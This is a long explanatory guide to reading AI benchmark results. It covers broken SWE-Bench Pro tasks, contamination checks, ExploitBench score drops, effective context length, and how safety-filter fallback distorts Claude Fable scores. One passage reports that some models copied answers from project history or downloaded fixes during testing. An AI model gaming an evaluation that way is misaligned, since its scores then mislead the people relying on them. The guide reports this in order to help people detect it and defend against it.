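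The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated each flagged task repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. This may be low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

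OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on that benchmark in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June for its own reasons, and OpenAI had criticized SWE-bench Verified just as strongly, although it had helped to build it. OpenAI named no replacement this time and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

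### Which faults lower a score and which raise it

The first four rows below list the kinds of fault OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, with some examples from SWE-bench Verified. The last two list ways a model can access the answer.

| Fault | Effect on scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | Lowers them | The tests require a function name that the description never gives |
| Requirements missing from the description | Lowers them | The description covers one problem and the tests cover three |
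| Misleading description | Lowers them | The description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two |
| Tests too lax | Raises them | An incomplete repair passes |
| Answer available during the test | Raises them | The model finds the original fix in the project's history |
| Contamination | Raises them | The model remembers the original fix from training |

Most of the broken Pro tasks lower scores, but lax tests can raise them by accepting wrong code. The engineers chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Even good tests can miss new bugs, and a project's maintainers may refuse code that passes all of them.

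SWE-Bench Pro had a serious flaw. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, explains that a model with ordinary command-line access could search a project's history for the fix or download the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied answers in this way. Some developers who still use it now block access to the answers themselves. For example, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, notes that the model's developers altered the official test environment to do this. Readers should look for a similar note beside any SWE-Bench Pro score.

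Researchers disagree about whether hints in the problem reports are a fault. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that for 32.67% of successful repairs on SWE-bench, the solution was in the report or its comments. Brand and Denain don't count this as a fault, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix.

The top scores on Pro need explaining. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks. The agents counted 200 broken tasks, about 30 of them broken mainly because their tests are too lax. The tests for the other 170 should tend to reject correct work, yet the model must have passed at least 26 of those tasks, or at least 36 by the engineers' count. The model may have inferred the missing requirements from nearby code or seen the answers, or the auditors may have been too severe. Finding out which would require the logs of each attempt, which is one argument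 for the proposal to publish an audit trail with every score.

### How to detect contamination

The most direct method is to ask the model for the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced original fixes or parts of them. Gemini gave the exact line of code that a fix had changed when given only the task's identification number.

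OpenAI published examples but no count. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had experts reveal each problem description to a model piece by piece and check whether the model supplied details they had not yet shown. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of Verified tasks, and recalled details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

Anyone with an account can try a rough version by turning off web search, giving the model the first half of a task description, and asking for the rest, along with the fix. Repeating this with similar material from outside the benchmark helps, because some details are easy to guess. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% on outside projects.

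Recall proves that a model has seen benchmark material, but it doesn't show how much this raised the model's score, since the model might have solved the task anyway. A weaker check is to compare successful answers with the original fixes. *DDBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for debugging distributed systems, did this for 204 successful repairs. In 44 of them, no line matched the original fix, and the researchers found no strong evidence of memorization. But a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker*.

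Another approach is to compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training ended. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that the original SWE-bench team found no link between a task's date and its difficulty. Wu and colleagues used a finer method. They tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, since success suggests that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when training ended.

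Removing the tasks that met both conditions cut the ten leading Verified entries' success rates by more than a fifth on repairs that take a person one to four hours. Verified has only about 40 such repairs, roughly 8% of its tasks, so this result rests on few cases. The effect also shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models, so newer models seem to rely less on remembered answers.

Testers can also alter the tasks. Chen and colleagues renamed the files and functions in each project, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program did or removing the bug. GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and three other models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. To check whether the changes had simply made the tasks harder, the team applied them to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) before the changes and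 19 after. A loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so this check is encouraging but small.

Some of that lost score reflected knowledge that is useful to customers, because renaming everything hides a project's familiar layout as well as the remembered answers. A firm that builds on Django benefits from a model that is familiar with Django, but a firm with only private code does not.

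Some vendors run their own checks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization and excluded the suspect problems from its headline scores.

### ExploitBench, old and new

Fresh tasks are the strongest check on contamination, but their results can be hard to interpret. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

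| | Original set | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 41 | 20 |
| Scoring | Combined result of five attempts, with partial credit | Complete attacks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% when it hit fewer limits) |

Contamination probably explains some of Astra's 61-point drop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model's 100% may be inflated because its training data included old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it remembered. Lee and Brumley had also put the benchmark's code online, along with transcripts from publicly available models, and later models could learn from both.

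The scoring also changed. On the original set, a flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts produces a complete attack. The new score appears to be an average over single attempts, because no whole number of successes out of 20 gives 39.0%, but 78 successes in 200 attempts does. Both of Sol's figures also fit 200 attempts.

If Astra has a 39% chance of success on each attempt at every new flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed 1 − 0.61^5 = 92% of the time. If it instead always succeeds on some flaws and never on others, extra attempts don't help, and the score stays at 39%. With the same number of attempts, the drop from 100% could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 61 points. Partial credit doesn't affect this comparison, because a score of 100% requires a complete attack on every flaw, but Sol's 78.5% does benefit from it.

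The new tasks may be harder as well. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete attack under the test's conditions. If eight don't, Astra succeeded in 65% of the attempts where success was possible. The new set also includes official releases of Chrome, whereas the original set tests only the JavaScript engine. With 20 flaws, the standard error could be as large as 11 percentage points.

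OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing the five-attempt score on the new set and the number of flaws with a known working attack. For now, 39.0% is the better guide to how Astra handles an unfamiliar flaw, and the 61-point difference is not a reliable measure of contamination.

### Can a flawed test still rank models?

A buyer choosing between two models may not care about the exact scores if the test ranks the models correctly. Suppose 30% of tasks are impossible, and two models solve 90% and 80% of the rest. They will score 63% and 56%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to seven, so random variation can hide it more easily.

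Some of the evidence supports this. Astra beats Sol on both versions of ExploitBench. When Chen and colleagues disguised the Verified tasks, DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept its large lead. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.1 swapped places, but they had started only about two points apart.

The argument fails when a fault helps some models more than others. Only models that look through the project history gain from answers left there, and contamination depends on each company's training data. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index with another test, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

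Private tasks can also separate models that look equal on public ones. In the results from Deng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 scored nearly the same on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, at 42.7% and 41.8%. On the startups' private code, GPT-5 scored 15.7% and Sonnet 4 scored 9.1%, a gap of more than two combined standard errors. Harder private tasks could explain why both scores fell, but not why Sonnet 4's fell so much more.

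Correcting flawed questions can change a ranking even more. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that looks for questions that unusually many models get wrong, then passes them to an AI model and to human reviewers in turn. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. In one case, correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. If the models' scores were close together, a few corrected questions could have caused this change.

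A large lead is probably real if it appears on two differently built tests, but a lead of a few points on one test with known faults is a poor reason to choose a model.

### Questions to ask before relying on a benchmark

1. What do the tasks look like? Have someone who knows the work read ten at random, with the grading rules. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a random ten will include at least one broken task 97% of the time, though the reader still has to recognise it.
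2. How much of the intended job do they cover? Check the programming languages, the size of the tasks and how many come from a single source.
3. Could a correct answer fail, or an incomplete one pass? Look for names, formats or features that the grader requires and the instructions omit.
4. Has anyone audited the test, and how did they choose the tasks? A fault rate among the hardest tasks is not the fault rate of the whole test.
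5. When did the questions and answers become public? Compare that date with the model's knowledge cutoff, which vendors usually publish.
6. Could the model look up the answers during the test? Check whether it had web access or the project's history.
7. Which tasks did the tester leave out? Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own machines. Anthropic's exclusions have a different purpose, so percentages from the two may not be comparable.
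8. Is there a fresh or private version? If so, check that it uses the same scoring and number of attempts before comparing the results.
9. How much room is left at the top? When the best models fail few tasks beyond the faulty ones, the test can no longer separate them.

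## Measuring how much of a context window is usable

Anyone can verify an advertised context window by sending a request that long and seeing whether the model accepts it. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so the whole novel would fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million. A buyer cares more about the effective context length, which is how much of the window the model can actually use. This depends on the task and on the standard the model has to meet, so one model can have many effective lengths.

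### Why models lose track of long inputs

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives three reasons why models use less context than they accept: the positions that training covers, how the model encodes position, and the limits of attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it generates the next one.

Training includes few examples of links between distant tokens, because most texts are far shorter than a million tokens. Even in a text that fills the window, only a quarter of token pairs are more than half the text's length apart, and only 1% are more than nine-tenths apart.

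Attention is a fixed budget that all the tokens share. The model gives each token a weight, and the share that goes to the passage with the answer is

share = *w* / (*w* + *r*)

where *w* is the weight of that passage and *r* is the total weight of everything else. Suppose the passage has a weight of 100, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens have a weight of 0.001 each, or 10 in total. The passage gets 100/110, or 91% of the attention. Now add one near-copy of the passage with a weight of 90. The share falls to 100/200, or 50%, so a single rival did far more harm than 10,000 tokens of padding.

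Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found this pattern in small open models. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. With neutral padding, one model stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the padding with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The largest model in this test had 3 billion parameters, so leading models may do much better. But real files often contain near-copies, such as six drafts of a contract, each with its own version of the payment clause, when only one version is in force.

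Larger models have also struggled with distracting passages. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes tests of 18 models, including some of the best of that year. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, while a distracting sentence gave the best writing advice from a college professor. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and it did more harm as the input got longer.

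The position of the answer in the context used to matter a great deal. *Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) cites earlier work in which retrieval success fell from 76% to 66% when the key information moved from first place to second. Chroma tried 11 positions in its simplest test and found no notable difference. Position is still worth checking on real documents, but buyers can't assume that every model does worse when the answer is in the middle.

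### What the long-context tests involve

Vendors and researchers use five main types of test. Below, 128K means about 128,000 tokens and 1M means about a million.

| Test | What the model must do | What changes as the input grows |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Find one planted sentence in unrelated text | The amount of irrelevant text |
| MRCR with eight needles | Reproduce one of eight replies to the same request in a long conversation | The amount of other conversation |
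| GraphWalks | Follow the links in a long list of connections, or name every item that links to a given one | The size of the network |
| Aggregation | Find facts spread through the text and count or combine them | Usually the number of facts |
| Question answering over real documents | Answer from reports, legal cases, novels or code | The number of competing passages |

*HELM Long Context*, by Mai and Attia, includes a sample from MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) in which the user in a long invented conversation repeatedly asks for a riddle about cars, among many other requests. At the end, the model must return the sixth car riddle, preceded by a random code. An answer without the code scores zero, and any other answer is scored on how closely it matches the right riddle. This is harder than finding a single needle because the other car riddles draw the model's attention away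 from the right one.

Testers sometimes use different versions of the same test. Some give credit on MRCR only for an exact match, and Mai and Attia report that Google's published results for Gemini 2.0 came from an internal version that outsiders could not access. Two MRCR percentages are comparable only if the number of needles, the input lengths and the scoring all match.

The last column of the table affects how to interpret a falling score. In a single-needle test, the task stays the same while the text around it grows. In GraphWalks, as Chroma points out, a longer input means a bigger network to search, so a lower score could result from the harder task, the longer input or both.

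Small changes in the question also affect performance. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models word lists about 128K tokens long and asked for a run of words that met certain conditions. When they asked for every such run instead, most models did much worse, even though there was still only one run to find and the right answer was the same. Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

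### One set of scores, several claims

Suppose a vendor tests a model at five lengths and gets these results:

| Input length | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 | 93 | 90 | 80 | 60 |

One way to summarise them is a length-weighted average, which counts each stretch of the range in proportion to its size. The average score is 94 between 8K and 16K, 91.5 between 16K and 32K, 85 between 32K and 64K, and 70 between 64K and 128K. The stretches are 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K long, and the whole range is 120K, so the result is

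(8 × 94 + 16 × 91.5 + 32 × 85 + 64 × 70) / 120 = 78.5

A plain average of the five scores is 83.6. The length-weighted figure is lower because more than half the range lies between 64K and 128K, where the model does worst.

Another way is to set a pass mark and define the effective length as the longest tested length at which the model passes. A pass mark of 85 gives an effective length of 32K, and a mark of 80 doubles it to 64K. At 60, the model passes at every tested length, so the vendor can claim the full 128K. A launch page could truthfully advertise both "95% accuracy" and "a 128K window", even though the model did not reach 95% accuracy at 128K.

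The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model scores 82 at every length. It wins on the length-weighted average, 82 to 78.5, but with a pass mark of 85 it has no effective length, while the first model has 32K. The first model is the better choice for a firm that mostly handles 20-page contracts, and the second is probably better for one that handles 300-page case files.

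Published definitions differ in this way. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, used the longest input at which a model outperformed a strong baseline. *Needle Threading* (2024) took the worst result across all positions of the needle, which is stricter. Paulsen looked for the length beyond which extra tokens cause a measurable decline. This is stricter still, since a tester with enough data can measure a very small decline. Anyone who quotes an effective length should therefore also state the task and the pass mark.

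### What tests found in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, the gap between advertised and effective context lengths was large. *AI-native Memory* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and ChatGLM were both advertised at 128K tokens, but their effective lengths on RULER were 64K and 4K, respectively. *Needle Threading* also found that most models' effective lengths were far below their advertised limits.

Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, had the largest advertised window of its time at 10 million tokens. Mai and Attia tested it on inputs of up to 128K tokens, just over 1% of that window, so that the inputs would fit every model they compared. Scout scored 0.171 out of 1 on MRCR and 47% on questions that required linking facts from different documents, but 85% on multiple-choice questions about novels.

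The other models also scored poorly on MRCR, where the best score among the 11 models was 0.256. Scout's overall average put it eighth. A model that often fails at 128K tokens is unlikely to do better at 10 million, which is 80 times as long, but these results don't measure Scout's performance at that length. Meta had published its own needle test results, but according to Mai and Attia, the company didn't specify which version of the test it used.

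Chroma's July 2025 report made "context rot" the usual name for the decline. Chroma kept the task the same and added only irrelevant text, which avoids the problem with GraphWalks. Performance still fell, and it fell faster when the question and the answer used different words, as they often do when a lawyer asks about "early exit" and the contract says "termination for convenience". Chroma benefits from this finding because it works on retrieval, which gives models short extracts instead of whole documents. It published its code, so others can check the results.

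### The newest vendor figures

OpenAI reports two MRCR results with eight needles for each of its latest models:

| Input length | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 256K–512K | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| 512K–1M | 96.3% | 73.8% |

The improvement is too large to be luck. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations each row covers, but if each covers about 100, the standard errors for the longer inputs would be at most 1.9 and 4.4 points, and the gap of 22.5 points would be nearly five times their combined standard error. About a year earlier, no model in Mai and Attia's comparison scored above 0.26 on much shorter inputs, although the test was set up differently, so this is only a rough comparison.

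A buyer should still read these figures narrowly. They are the best scores at any effort setting, and MRCR measures whether a model can find and copy a passage, which is only part of reviewing a contract. OpenAI's table has no Claude or Gemini scores in either row, so it doesn't show whether Astra does better than those models on this test.

### ATLAS: 26 models up to a million tokens

The broadest independent comparison is *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), which predates Astra. It tested 26 models on 6,438 tasks. It measured seven abilities at lengths from 8K to 1M tokens: retrieval, aggregation, multi-step reasoning, question answering, learning from examples in the prompt, understanding code and remembering a long conversation. It also measured an eighth, general reasoning over long documents, using documents at their original length.

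Each model gets two overall scores. One covers lengths from 8K to 128K and the other covers 8K to 1M, both built on the length-weighted average explained above. The relative decay is the percentage by which the second score falls below the first. It averaged 24.3% across the 26 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score, 8K–128K | Score, 8K–1M | Relative decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
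| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 score nearly the same in the first column but are almost ten points apart in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads up to 128K and Claude Opus 4.6 leads up to 1M.

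One feature of the method raises the decay figures, and another lowers them. When an input was longer than a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, so at 256K it no longer received the whole input, and its score fell to 54.4 from 66.4 at 128K. Part of the average decay therefore comes from inputs that didn't fit, which a buyer could have predicted from the specification. The score for general reasoning, however, is the same in both columns, which makes the overall decline smaller. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 13% on the three basic abilities and 12% on the four practical ones, but only 8.5% overall.

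The losses also vary widely by ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score, measured on MRCR with eight needles, fell from 85.0 at lengths up to 128K to 49.7 over the full range to 1M. Because the second score includes the results below 128K, the model must have averaged only about 45 between 128K and 1M. It still scored 98.3 at learning from examples over the full range. GLM-5 lost 81% of its question-answering score but none of its score for learning from examples. Nearly all the models continued to understand code well, possibly because this depends more on nearby text.

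Models that did well on the basic abilities did not always do well on practical tasks either. At context lengths up to 128K tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on basic abilities and twelfth on practical tasks, while Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on basic abilities and sixth on practical tasks. A good MRCR score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do any other kind of long-context work.

Few buyers will repeat the full test. It takes about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, which would cost at least $17,000 at Astra's basic price of $10 per million. Huang and colleagues found that testing at 128K alone uses 14.5% of the tokens and ranks the models in almost the same order. But testing only at that length misses sudden drops at greater lengths, such as GLM-4.7's fall from 30.1 at 128K to 7.0 at 256K.

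### Why scattered evidence is harder

Two questions about the same long document can differ greatly in difficulty. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, define three properties that help to explain why:

- Evidence scope is the share of the input that the model needs in order to answer.
- Evidence dispersion is the share of the unneeded text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
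- Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. To say which of two films came out first, a model looks up two dates and then compares them. The depth is two, because it can look up the dates in either order.

Suppose a contract is 100,000 tokens long and an answer depends on three clauses of 200 tokens each. The scope is 600/100,000, or 0.6%, wherever the clauses are. If the clauses span 2,000 tokens, 1,400 of the contract's 99,400 unneeded tokens lie between them, so the dispersion is 1.4%. If they span from token 5,000 to token 95,000, the dispersion is 90%.

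The LURCH benchmark tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions with inputs of 32K to 256K tokens. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of input length within the same task lowered scores by 1.13 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.01 points when it was dispersed.

The two-point loss with dispersed evidence is small, although Qin and colleagues call it sharp. The comparison covers only ordinary differences in length within each task, and a jump from 32K to 1M tokens would probably lower scores far more. The study is also observational, so dispersed questions may be harder for other reasons. The more useful result for a buyer is that questions low in both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above the average for their task, while questions high in both scored 2.9 points below it. A test that uses only questions with the answer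 in one place will overstate how well a model compares clauses across a long agreement.

### The claim of a 99% shortfall

Paulsen's paper reports that all the models tested fell short of their advertised windows "by as much as 99 percent", and that most had severely degraded by the time the context reached 1,000 tokens. The abstract of the revised version, published in April 2026, repeats this claim.

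The test used invented rows of data such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons". Eleven models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, answered four types of question: how many objects one person had, how many objects were of one type or colour, how many objects there were in total, and what the matching counts were, sorted by owner's name. Paulsen shuffled the rows, gradually added more, and marked over 66,000 answers right or wrong.

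The results show convincingly that accuracy fell as the number of rows increased and that the decline depended on the question. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, was among the best models at adding up one type of object but among the worst at finding a single person's count. The results are much weaker evidence about context windows, because for three of the four questions more rows also meant more work. Accuracy on a sum would fall sharply even if the model could read a million tokens perfectly. A row takes roughly ten tokens, so 1,000 tokens contain about 100 numbers to add. A model that handles each number correctly 99% of the time would get the whole sum right only 37% of the time (0.99^100), and under 1% of the time with 500 numbers.

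The question about a single person avoids this problem because the answer is always in one row. Models did best on this question, although Paulsen reports that none stayed reliable up to its full context window.

The percentage shortfall can also mislead, because it grows with the advertised window even if the model gets no worse. A model that can reliably add up 5,000 tokens of rows falls 96% short of a 128K window and 99.5% short of a 1M window.

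The 99% figure is therefore a good reason not to ask a model of that period to total a long table without tools. A buyer who needs such a total should have the model write a short program to calculate it, or use a spreadsheet. The figure does not mean that 99% of a window is useless for finding a clause or answering questions about a report.

### Two rules of thumb

Engineers often advise using only half of the advertised window. This advice fits RULER's result for GPT-4. Qin and colleagues summarise RULER as showing that models' effective lengths rarely exceeded half their advertised lengths. The engineering notes *long context* link the same fraction to a 2024 paper on Meta's Llama 3, which could effectively use only half of its 128K window.

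The usable share of a context window isn't always half, as ChatGLM's 4K out of 128K shows. Among current models, half is quite a good estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least for retrieval, since Sol scored 91.5% in the upper part of the first half of its window and 73.8% in the second half. On the same test, half looks too low for Astra. It was probably too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro's million-token window, since that model averaged about 45 on eight-needle retrieval between 128K and 1M.

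The other common advice is to stay under about 100,000 tokens. Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”* quotes an early version from June 2025, in which a commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the decline became apparent "around 100k tokens (with Gemini 2.5)". That was one user's experience with one model. In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, put the limit for coding at 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek.

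The ATLAS results partly support the 100,000-token limit. Most of the 26 models were still broadly stable at 128K, and several dropped sharply after that. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 5 to 15 points between 128K and 1M, so a firm that held them to 100,000 tokens would give up a lot of useful capacity. Staying under the limit also doesn't guarantee good results. Models struggled with inputs of about 128K in Jain and Velingker's tests, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

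A limit of 100,000 tokens is a reasonable starting point for an untested model, but a firm that regularly sends longer inputs should measure the usable limit itself. Staying under 100,000 tokens also avoids the higher prices some vendors charge for long inputs, which Willison says start at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 272,000 for GPT-5.4. Anthropic dropped its extra charge for long inputs on two Claude models in March 2026.

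### Finding the limit on your own documents

The steps below vary the length while keeping the questions the same.

1. Write 50 questions with known answers from documents you actually use. Include some whose evidence is in one place and some that need several distant passages, in roughly the proportions of your real work.
2. Choose the pass mark before seeing any results. A search tool for a researcher who will check every answer can have a lower mark than a system that sends answers to customers.
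3. For each question, build inputs of 16K, 32K, 64K, 128K and 256K tokens. Keep the evidence in all of them and fill the rest with your own similar documents, including old drafts and superseded policies. Unrelated text makes the test too easy.
4. Vary where the evidence falls, and put the question after the documents. Willison quotes advice from Anthropic that this order can improve answers by up to 30%.
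5. Check how many tokens the model actually received. Willison once sent about 63,000 tokens of code to a model on his own computer and got a description of only the last file. The software that ran the model had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had silently discarded the rest.
6. Run every input at the effort setting you will pay for, and plot the score against length. The effective length is the longest one at which the model passes, provided it also passes at every shorter length.

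This takes 50 × 496,000, or about 25 million input tokens. At Astra's price that is roughly $250, plus the cost of the answers.

With 50 questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of five points, so a dip of three or four points between two lengths could easily be due to chance. Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive. For example, between 64K and 128K, eight answers might change from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. If length made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the decline is probably real.

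### When to search or split instead

If the model fails at the length you need, two common alternatives are retrieval and splitting. In retrieval, software searches the documents and gives the model only the relevant passages. In splitting, the model works through one part at a time, and a final step combines the results.

Belcak and colleagues tested a more flexible kind of retrieval, in which long documents were stored as files and the model used ordinary command-line tools to search and read parts of them. When its working notes grew too long, the model summarised them and continued. On seven benchmarks, they compared this method with giving the model the whole input at once. Selective reading raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by 1.0 to 30.9 points, while the change in Claude Opus 4.5's scores ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40.0. They estimate that the method cut costs by a factor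 of at least four for both models.

The largest gains for Claude Opus 4.5 probably overstate the benefit, because some of the inputs were longer than its 200,000-token window. The tools also let a model search for exact words, which helps a lot when the test uses planted sentences. But selective reading also did well on the benchmarks built from real reports, legal cases and academic papers. For many firms, it is likely to be cheaper and more accurate than filling the window.

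Simple retrieval is riskier when an answer depends on several passages. If the search finds each needed passage 95% of the time and a question needs four, it finds all four only 0.95^4 = 81% of the time, which limits the model's accuracy on such questions to 81%. In that case, a model that scores 85% with the whole document in its window is the better choice.

Splitting the text works well when each part can be handled separately. To list the expiry dates in 300 leases, a firm should give the model one lease at a time and use ordinary software to assemble the list. Splitting works badly when the answer depends on how the parts relate, as when a definition on page 4 changes the meaning of a clause on page 210. A document like that should go in whole if it fits within the measured limit. If it doesn't, the model should be able to reread any part, and the firm can use the same 50 questions to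 test whether that works.

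## Checking that the model served is the model that was scored

Everything so far assumes that a customer's requests reach the model that the tester scored, but sometimes they don't. A safety filter may refuse a request or pass it to a weaker model. The vendor's app may use different instructions from the developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. If a model's weights are free to download, the customer's host may be running a compressed copy. A vendor or host can also change any of this after launch without telling anyone.

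### What happened to a flagged request

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safety filters, which were smaller AI systems that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or building advanced AI models, as well as attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model.

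What happened to a flagged request depended on how the customer reached the model. According to the system card (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The developer interface refused the request and returned a reason, unless the developer had set up a fallback. In some other Anthropic products, fallback was automatic and customers could not turn it off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

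Testers therefore had to decide how to score a refusal. Vals AI, which tests models mainly on business tasks, turned fallback on for Claude Fable 5 because the model so often refused biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. In September it did the same for the next version, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

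| Test | Model | Score with fallback | Score with fallback tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 54.33% |

Fable 5 itself correctly answered 110 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, or 55.56%. Opus 4.8 supplied about 75 more correct answers, two in five of those behind the 93.18% score. Without Opus 4.8's answers, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The overall Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points, so very few of its tasks can have triggered the filters. A buyer who looked only at the index would not learn that the model refused a large share of science questions.

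SRE Bench takes its name from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. A fallback model assisted on 195 of its 262 tasks, so a site reliability team buying Fable 5.1 would often be using another model. The two scores correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, which means Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 assisted tasks were solved (16%). This gap doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is two and a half times as good as its replacements, because the filters may have triggered more often on harder tasks.

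Filters also interfere with work that has little to do with their purpose. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), examines Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip programming. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same underlying model. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is 1.8 combined standard errors, which is too small to establish a real difference from the scores alone. But Anthropic, which has the logs, attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity filters intervened.

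### Which score to use

Neither way of scoring is wrong, and the choice depends on how the buyer will use the model.

| The buyer's situation | The score to read |
|---|---|
| Staff will use the vendor's app | The score with fallback |
| The firm's software will use the developer interface with fallback on | The score with fallback, plus the share of tasks that fell back |
| The firm's software will use the developer interface without fallback | The score with refusals counted as failures |
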